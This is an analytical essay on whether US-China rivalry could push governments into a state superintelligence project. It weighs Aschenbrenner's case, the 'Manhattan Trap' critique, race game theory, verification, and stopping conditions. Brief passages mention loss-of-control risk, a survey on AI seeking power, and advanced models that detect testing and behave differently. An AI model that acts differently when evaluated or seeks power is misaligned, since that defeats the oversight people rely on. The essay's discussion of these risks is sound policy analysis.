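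Opponents of a policy can also invoke the rival. At a House hearing in July 2026, covered in *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026), the Republican chairman, Brian Babin, warned that the Chinese Communist Party had made AI a national priority and was "spending accordingly". Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, replied that the administration was strengthening China by cutting university research. Both sides accepted that the US was competing with China but disagreed about how to win, so invoking China did not settle where the money should go.

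Like Apollo, the Genesis Mission followed an earlier plan. The Energy Department had proposed a similar program called FASST in 2024, before DeepSeek's model caused alarm. But the Genesis Mission has much less funding than Apollo had. Matching the share of GDP that the Manhattan Project or Apollo took in its peak year would now cost more than $120 billion in a single year.

### Private money and the companies' race

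Companies are the ones spending on that scale. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes that some observers regard the AI build-out as the largest technology-driven investment surge. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments as it prepared to go public in November 2026. Most of that money is committed to computing and infrastructure.

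| Source of money | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Senate draft for Genesis work, fiscal 2027 | $468 million | Not yet law |
| White House request for the AI and quantum office, fiscal 2027 | $1.2 billion | Both chambers refused it |
| Industry contributions to Genesis | $2.5 billion | Partly computing power and model access |
| Federal agencies' commitments to Genesis | Over $5 billion | Probably much of it from existing budgets |
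| One company's future commitments (Anthropic) | About $895 billion | Spread over future years |

Anthropic's commitments are nearly 180 times what the agencies have pledged to Genesis, and more than twice the Planetary Society's inflation-adjusted figure for the whole lunar effort of the 1960s. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic has promised to spend the money over many years and will have to earn or raise most of it first; its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion. Even if heavily discounted, though, this one company's commitments would be far larger than the public program.

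The private spending is weak evidence that fear of China gets projects funded, because investors are paying for competition among American companies. Anthropic's revenue had grown twelvefold in a year, and it was competing for customers with OpenAI and Google. It would need the computing power even if China had no AI industry.

Companies also invoke China, but for different purposes than governments do. An official who says the country is in a race usually wants a legislature to pay for something, and has to defend the request again the next year. A company mostly wants permission or protection. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that if Chinese developers could train on any data while American companies could not rely on fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". Anthropic argued for tighter controls on chip exports. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued for selling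 China more chips so that its developers would keep building on American technology. Companies thus used the same race to argue for opposite policies, and each said that winning required a policy that suited its business. They may still be sincere, as the Air Force was in 1960, but their agreement that there is a race is weak evidence about China.

A government could also become a shareholder in a company, an idea the Congressional Research Service examined in August 2026. This would create a state AI project only if officials also directed what the company builds.

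### The September accord and the polls

In September 2026 several of the companies changed their message. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI made a similar pledge and paused training of its most capable models. Trump had dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" earlier that month, but on 29 September he and leading AI executives signed an accord on the safety of the most capable models.

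The accord is voluntary. Under its first deadlines, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). In the month of the signing, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

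Judged by budgets and formal ratings, the accord shows little political priority for safety. The president also showed none of Kennedy's alarm at the prospect of coming second. A government that believed superintelligence was close and that China might reach it first would have had strong reason to object when a leading American company stopped training its best models, but the president held a signing ceremony with the industry. He may have expected the pause to be short or thought the American lead was comfortable.

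The public is more worried about AI than the government is. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 percent of American adults hold that view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8 percent think AI is developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

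A state AI project could still go ahead despite these poll results, since Congress funded Apollo against public opinion. But people objected to Apollo's cost, while many now fear the goal itself. A president who wanted to build superintelligence before China would have to ask voters who want AI development to slow down to support a faster program, or keep the work secret. Public concern could also help a different kind of project, because people who think private companies are developing AI too fast might prefer that the government take over. The pollsters did not ask about that in either poll, or test whether telling people that China was catching up changed their answers.

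So far, public concern has led to promises from companies more than to laws or money. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) urges Congress to set up a bipartisan commission quickly because the people building the technology are themselves raising the alarm. Even she describes the aim as protecting the public while "maintaining America's lead in AI development".

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

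Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the race between the United States and China to build superintelligence began as an American story. He accepts that the two countries compete in AI, but disputes that the Chinese government was trying to reach superintelligence first when Americans started saying so. Chinese policy concentrated on using AI throughout the economy, and there was no sign of a national program to build a superintelligent system. He worries that the story could become true if Chinese leaders come to believe that the United States is racing.

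Much of the evidence since then supports him. In August 2025 China's cabinet issued its "AI Plus" plan, which aims for AI devices and agents to reach 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. These targets are for use, not for a level of intelligence. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, testified in April at a House committee hearing titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". He said that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers, who want to put AI to use. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* also describes China as competing on deployment, partly because of its own constraints.

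Even the commission that had asked for a Manhattan Project came to a similar view. *Two Loops* (2026), a staff paper it published in March, argues that China could build an advantage by running open models in its factories and collecting the data they produce, with less need for the best chips. *A Plain-English Guide to the AI Tech Stack* (2026), which the commission published in June, describes the United States and China as following different theories of how to lead in AI. If that is right, a crash program for AGI would not counter China's strategy.

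There is also a good case that China is in a race to AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to the development of AGI, though the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI. Chinese companies have been clearer about their goals. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said his company aims to build AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called superintelligence the ultimate aim. The United States has no state AI project either, so if American companies can be in a race, Chinese ones can too.

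The Chinese state is also moving closer to those companies. DeepSeek has been in advanced talks to raise $7.35 billion, with a state-backed AI fund leading the investment. War on the Rocks attributes this more to the company's shortage of computing power than to a wish to serve the government, but the investment could have the same result. In April 2026 regulators ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese roots. In October the government published draft rules to restrict or ban exports of 23 AI technologies, including large language models, a step governments do not usually take with technology they regard as an ordinary product. 商傳媒's *中國AI全球戰略佈局* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of an analysis by the European think tank Bruegel, reports the draft rules.

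Policy documents might also omit a secret Chinese AI program. China kept its prototype chipmaking machine secret for most of 2025 and could hide an AI program too, although the many advanced chips needed to train a leading model are harder to hide than a team of engineers. The lack of public evidence doesn't prove that no such program exists, but it would be a worse mistake, and one people have made before, to treat it as a sign of concealment.

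A small gap between Chinese and American models shows that China could join a race, but not that its government has decided to. The best Chinese models are some months behind the leading American ones. Sebastian Raschka reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models on one independent index in early December. The real gap is probably wider, because the top American companies have stronger models that they have not released. The House Homeland Security Committee also concluded that much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities extracted from American models, for example by training on their answers. Such copying can keep a follower close but cannot put it ahead.

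China's leaders want to depend less on the United States. In April 2025 Xi Jinping called for an "independent and controllable" AI ecosystem, from chips to software. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, describes this emphasis as fairly new. Earlier official documents called for international cooperation, and the change followed American efforts to hold back Chinese AI. According to the Bruegel analysis, Beijing now aims for parity with the United States by 2030, not dominance. But what parity requires will change as American AI advances, and if American companies build superintelligence, a government seeking parity will presumably want it too.

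Ó hÉigeartaigh's description fits 2024 better than late 2026. The Chinese government still has no known program for superintelligence, but since 2024 it has tied its AI companies more closely to the state and begun to guard their work. Similarly, the Soviet Union approved a Moon landing only after the United States had committed to one.

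## Whether rivalry would push a state into a dangerous AI project

Nobody has found a state AI project in the United States or China. Some writers want the United States to start one, and others think it would be a disaster. Many on both sides agree that superintelligence could be a decisive weapon, but they disagree about what a government that believed this should do.

### The case for a state project

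Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case in June 2024 in his online essay series Situational Awareness. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that a country with superintelligence could run the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers, and so complete decades of military research in a few years. He compares the likely result with the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, even against a nuclear power, because better sensors and swarms of tiny drones could find and disable its missiles and submarines.

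He expects China to compete seriously once its leaders understand what is at stake. China can build power plants faster than the United States, and it could steal algorithms or finished models from American companies with poor security.

Aschenbrenner also answers the usual objection that racing is unsafe. He agrees that nobody yet knows how to reliably control systems much smarter than people, and that a close race would leave no time to find out. He therefore wants a lead of about two years, not two months. The leader could then pause for six months at a critical point, or move much of its computing power from making models more capable to making them safe. Once rivals saw that they could not win, the United States would offer them a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in their affairs, and they would accept safety rules in return.

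*IV. The Project* gives three reasons for putting the government in charge. A private company probably cannot keep out a determined foreign intelligence service without official vetting, constant monitoring and guards for its data centers. Competing companies would each fear that a pause would let the others pass, whereas a merged project could decide to stop. The essay also objects to letting one chief executive control the most powerful weapon in the world, when governments have long-tested institutions for controlling armies. It does not insist on nationalization. The companies could work under contract, much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work for the Pentagon, with Congress involved and the Senate confirming key officials.

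Aschenbrenner admits he is not confident the government would be competent. He mainly forecasts that some kind of project will be under way by 2027 or 2028, whether or not it is a good one. He expected Washington to become frightened around 2026 or 2027. By the end of 2026 the public and several AI companies were alarmed, but the government had responded with a voluntary accord.

Later advocates emphasize different parts of the case. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) focuses on security and asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. It also warns that a national project would be hard to set up and protect. If Chinese intelligence already has sources among the companies' staff, a government project that recruited from those companies could hire some of them. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University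 Press, still calls on the "Free World" to win the race to AGI and to avert the existential risks that the winner would still face.

The most recent call for state control does not depend on rivalry with China. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman argues that a weapon of mass destruction should not belong to oligarchs. When readers thought he was proposing a bailout, he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that he wanted the government to seize the companies. A government that took them over for his reasons might slow them down, so a takeover would not necessarily lead to a state AI project.

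### How a race could defeat its purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the premises of the race for the sake of argument: that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this, act rationally and put their own survival first. They argue that these premises make racing self-defeating, because it could lead to war, loss of control or the end of democracy at home.

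A government that expects to be at a rival's mercy has reason to attack before the rival finishes, perhaps with cyberattacks or strikes on data centers and chip factories. If its spies can steal the rival's research, it can keep up without attacking, but then the rival has no lead. Katzke and Futerman allow three exceptions. The threatened government may not understand what superintelligence means, in which case there is no race. It may not know how close the rival's project is to finishing, which is unlikely for a project so large. Or it may expect to win, which implies a close race with no time for safety.

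Aschenbrenner concedes part of this, writing that the incentives for a first strike would be "tremendous". One purpose of his proposed deal is to prevent a last-ditch attack.

The three exceptions leave out an ordinary reason not to attack, which is that attacking is too dangerous. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless activity, and are unsure that an attack would stop the work. In the early 1960s the United States considered attacking China's nuclear sites and decided against it, even though China did not yet have a bomb. Racing costs money, but an attack could start a nuclear war, so a government might believe in superintelligence strongly enough to fund its own project but not to attack a rival's.

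The danger is still real. Rendall and colleagues think a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Taiwan also makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, and the United States and China could already fight over the island.

A superintelligence able to overpower China's military could probably overpower America's too, so the power that makes it worth racing for would also make losing control of it catastrophic. Katzke and Futerman add that the argument for racing also implies a higher risk of losing control. A lead is decisive only if AI improves too quickly for rivals to catch up, and such rapid improvement leaves little time to adapt the methods of control.

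That second point depends on how fast AI improves, and the premise may be wrong. OpenAI observes in a paper on international security that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic strength have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons have. If superintelligence spreads through the economy as electricity did, there will be more time to make it safe, but a state could also bear to come second, so the case for a crash program would be much weaker.

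Aschenbrenner's two-year lead would help only if the leader gave some of it up. States have differed in whether they slow down when a rival appears to be behind. Kennedy declined to pay for the fastest Moon schedule when he learned that the Soviets might not be close, but the builders of the atomic bomb did not slow down when they found that Germany had none. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would treat safety as an important goal, since it has sought global dominance in AI while showing little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend.

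Katzke and Futerman argue that even a fully controlled system would endanger democracy. The few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over other Americans as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. The system itself would have to refuse illegal orders, as soldiers should. Working out which orders are illegal takes political debate, and a rushed, secret project would leave no time for it.

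This objection is weaker against a state project than against superintelligence in general, because a company that built superintelligence would have the same power and fewer legal constraints. Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies with the president, who can order a nuclear launch alone. Most Americans are uncomfortable with that authority too. But the objection does weaken the argument that the United States must race to protect democracy.

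### Two states, two sets of payoffs

Two governments that both regard a race as terrible could still be unable to avoid it, depending on what each thinks it would gain by racing alone. Suppose each government must choose to race or refrain without knowing what the other will do. The table gives the value of each outcome to one of them, and the situation is the same for the other.

| This state | Its rival | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
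|---|---|---|---|
| Refrains | Refrains | 10 | 10 |
| Races | Refrains | 12 | 2 |
| Races | Races | 1 | 1 |
| Refrains | Races | 0 | 0 |

The numbers for the trust dilemma come from Katzke and Futerman. Raising only the value of racing alone, from 2 to 12, turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma.

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better whatever the rival does. It gives a state 12 instead of 10 if the rival refrains, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 1, although each would get 10 if both refrained. Better information about the rival would not help, because a state would race even if it were certain that its rival would refrain.

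In the trust dilemma, racing alone is worth only 2 because the winner might provoke a war, lose control of its system or lose its democracy. Each state wants to do whatever the other does. If *p* is the probability that the rival refrains, the choices are worth:

- Refrain: 10*p*
- Race: 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

Refraining is better when *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 percent, so a state would race only if it was nearly certain that its rival would.

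Katzke and Futerman conclude that even far from perfect verification could keep both states out of a race. But in their numbers, refraining while the rival races is only one point worse than racing too. They also assume that governments treat being at an adversary's mercy as the worst outcome, which suggests a bigger penalty. If the last number in the table is −50 instead of 0, refraining is worth 60*p* − 50 and beats racing only when *p* is above 51/59, or about 86 percent. Both states still prefer mutual restraint, but each now has to be fairly sure that the other will refrain.

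The disagreement with Aschenbrenner is largely about the size of that penalty. A state needs only weak assurances to stay out of a race that would probably destroy both sides, because it would gain little by joining. It needs strong assurances if joining would give it a good chance of survival and staying out would mean subjection.

Race framing works by changing *p*. Suppose the penalty is large and each government is 90 percent sure that the other will refrain, so neither races. Then officials and companies in one country start to describe AI as a race, and their government's confidence in the rival falls to 80 percent. Refraining is now worth −2 and racing 1.8, so the government starts a project. The rival, which had no project, sees this one and starts to race as well. Each side ends up with 1 instead of 10, and the first government will probably take the rival's response as proof that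 it was right.

Race framing can also make the penalty for being left behind seem larger, so each side needs more confidence that the other will hold back before it does so itself. In a prisoner's dilemma, the larger penalty makes no difference because both sides would race anyway.

The critique *Against Aschenbrenner* uses securitization theory, which studies how leaders come to treat an issue as a matter of survival that justifies emergency measures, to describe the same process. It argues that Aschenbrenner puts national security so far ahead of the security of humanity that he never properly considers a pause.

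A government could also race knowing the danger. Katzke and Futerman imagine a United States that is close to building superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore goes ahead, accepting a 10 percent chance of a disaster that threatens human survival. It would stop if it thought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence was below 10 percent.

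The two governments may see different payoffs. If one is confident that it can control superintelligence, it may value winning alone at 12 and race regardless of what it expects the other to do. The other must then race or be left behind. Mutual restraint therefore requires both governments to fear the technology itself. Katzke and Futerman assume that both are rational and well informed enough to do so, which is generous given how little alarm governments have shown so far.

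### China's conduct and the difficulty of verifying restraint

Rendall and colleagues describe a slightly different set of three risks from a race: the United States could lose, the race could start a war, and people could lose control of the AI it produces. They consider the first two familiar from earlier arms races and the third new.

War could also start without a deliberate decision to stop a rival's project. Governments short of time in a crisis might let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating that decision. Nobody can count AI capabilities as analysts count missiles, so two countries could enter a confrontation, each believing it was stronger. Another danger is losing control of the AI itself. In a 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that AI would seek power by 2043. Such forecasts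 are very uncertain, but the survey shows that the fear is common among people who know the technology.

They conclude that China's government does not, at least in public, talk or act as though it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that accompanied the nuclear arms race. They also question whether the US government has consistently raced, since it has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. China's draft limits on AI exports, announced the same month, are a step toward the technology controls they found missing.

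A more difficult reply is that even if China is not racing now, the United States might not be able to tell if it started. Aschenbrenner argues that the arms control of the 1980s was stable because each side kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain a decisive advantage by cheating. A ban on all nuclear weapons would be unstable, because a country that secretly built a few could dominate the rest. He thinks an agreement not to build superintelligence would have the same weakness if a lead of a few months were enough to win.

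Katzke and Futerman answer that a superintelligence project would need enormous data centers, which are visible by satellite. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring built into the chips could supply more evidence. Aschenbrenner's own forecasts support this argument, since he expects the largest computing cluster to cost a trillion dollars and use 100 gigawatts of power, and a cluster that size would be hard to build in secret.

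A country might not need to build anything in secret, however. Arms control tends to work best when inspectors can easily distinguish a weapon from civilian technology and when the economy does not depend on the technology involved. Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general does not meet these conditions, but argue that a superintelligence project would. This was easier to believe in 2024 than it is now, when companies are committing hundreds of billions of dollars to computing for ordinary customers. Satellite images can show a data center but not the kind of model inside it. A government could keep an agreement for years and then take over its companies' data centers for a forbidden project.

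Technical progress will probably make an AI agreement harder to verify. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that more efficient algorithms, or training spread across many sites, could make violations harder to detect. Rendall and colleagues think it likely that people will eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. An agreement that relied on watching large data centers might last some years but not indefinitely.

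*Are you really in a race?* describes a case in which one side showed restraint and the other did not believe it. President Nixon announced the end of the American biological weapons program in 1969, and in 1972 the two superpowers signed a treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet Union assumed the Americans would cheat and, at least partly for that reason, built the largest biological weapons program in history.

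### What carries over from earlier projects

Mistaken estimates of a rival are at least as likely with AI as they were with missiles. Analysts could eventually photograph the places where Soviet missiles should have been, but they can't photograph a new algorithm. Belfield recommends watching for leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing, and tracking computing power and government spending.

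Several readers of Belfield's article objected that he had picked cases in which fear of the rival was exaggerated, and that racing was the right choice given the real uncertainty about Hitler's plans. Belfield replied that he meant to give a cautionary example, not to show that such mistakes are typical, and he agreed that the scientists were arguably right to begin. Governments have also underestimated their rivals, as the United States did before the first Soviet atomic test. The record is a good reason to keep checking whether a rival is racing, but it doesn't justify assuming that the rival isn't.

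A state also risks provoking its rival into starting a project of its own, although some rivals start without provocation. The Soviet Moon landing program and China's expanded effort to make chips both followed American moves, but Soviet scientists were working on a hydrogen bomb before Truman decided to pursue one. Katzke and Futerman point out that prominent Americans have publicly called for using AI to gain military superiority, and that officials in Beijing and Moscow can read these statements.

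AI development would continue without a government project because AI companies already have customers, investors and spending commitments. A state project would add an agency, contractors and secrecy, which could keep the project going after the fear of China had faded. Finishing a superintelligence could itself be a disaster, whereas the Manhattan Project produced weapons that people could keep in storage.

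The biggest practical difference from the Manhattan Project is that private companies lead AI development. The government owned the Manhattan Project, and there was no commercial market for nuclear chain reactions. In the Genesis Mission, by contrast, the government is a "mere tenant" of technology companies, according to a South China Morning Post opinion piece. Washington could change that by merging the companies' work, as Aschenbrenner suggests. This would end the race among them, which could make domestic development safer. But it could worsen the international race, because China would then face a military program run by the American state instead of several firms competing for customers.

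In the two-state example, a government can stay out of the race just by deciding not to join. Because private companies lead AI development, a real government would also have to stop its own companies from building superintelligence. If it did not, a rival might reasonably conclude that the country was racing even without a state project.

The nuclear comparison fits badly in other ways. Gibbons cites an argument that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to the public release of a powerful model that anyone can use and improve. A race to superintelligence would also have no agreed finish line. A test explosion shows that a bomb works, but experts could disagree for years about whether a system was superintelligent, and each side might keep going because it was unsure whether the other had succeeded.

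*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, including its early development, arms agreements and domestic safety rules. It concludes that the comparison can inform policy even though the technologies differ. The comparison is more convincing for lessons about how frightened governments behave than for lessons about how to control the finished product.

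### Stopping conditions and a crash program for safety

A government that starts a project could decide in advance what would end it. The Manhattan Project had no such rule. In the discussion of his article, Belfield says that stopping a sprint is probably harder than not starting one. He notes that a large military and industrial lobby had a stake in the growth of the Soviet biological weapons program. Stopping conditions would therefore be easiest to set before the government awards contracts.

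One possible condition is that the project stops if the rival turns out to have no comparable one. People who work on the project should not judge whether the rival has one, as the Air Force's estimates of Soviet missiles showed. The burden of proof matters even more. If the project stops only when officials prove that the rival is idle, it will probably never stop, because someone can always suspect a deception, as Oppenheimer did in 1944. The rule is more likely to work if funding lapses each year unless officials produce fresh evidence that the rival is racing.

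Another condition is to stop if people cannot show that they can control the system. Aschenbrenner imagines a case where this would be hard to apply. The safety measurements are ambiguous and a three-month delay might settle the matter, but according to intelligence reports, China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. The rule would have to count an ambiguous result as a failure, because a rule to stop only if the system is unsafe would not help when nobody knows whether it is. Even a good result might mean little, since Rendall and colleagues report that the most advanced models can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes behave differently.

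Leaders could also break their own rule. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any promise could bind a government that thinks its survival is at stake, so they rely on verification. Publicly making each country's restraint conditional on inspections of the other would be stronger than a private resolution to be careful.

Researchers might be able to enforce the conditions by threatening to leave. Belfield argues that a sprint to AGI cannot succeed without leading scientists, but he notes that Oppenheimer, Fermi and others opposed the hydrogen bomb program and then worked on it after Truman overruled them. AI could weaken this threat further. Aschenbrenner expects AI systems to have replaced most of the labs' employees by the time superintelligence is close.

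*A+AI* (2024) also calls for a crash program, but for research on AI safety, under international control and with thousands or even tens of thousands of researchers. For comparison, the Manhattan Project employed about 40,500 people at its peak, not counting construction workers. *A+AI* quotes an objection that ten thousand researchers would have ten thousand different ideas of what AI safety means, and concludes that the project should start fairly small.

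Friederich and Dung make a more fundamental objection in *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment* (2026). Alignment means getting AI to pursue the goals that people intend. They argue that talk of "solving" it often assumes that:

- alignment is all or nothing
- it is a single natural category
- it is mainly a scientific and technical problem
- people can realistically achieve it
- researchers can clearly define and test it

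Each assumption may be false. For instance, a system might behave well in some settings and badly in others, and whose goals it should serve is a political question. Friederich and Dung worry that the comparison with the Manhattan Project could encourage irresponsibly fast AI development. A government might, for example, announce that its safety project has succeeded and take this as permission to go ahead.

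They object to the idea of a single finish line, not to safety research. Dung also co-wrote the October 2026 paper, which recommends that countries do such research both alone and together, and share the results with rivals. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. No country benefits if a rival loses control of a superintelligence, and sharing safety research would also signal that a government did not want to race.

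Congress might be reluctant to fund research that was partly meant to help China. However, the closest precedent among American megaprojects, the space station, gained votes in the House after Russia joined it.
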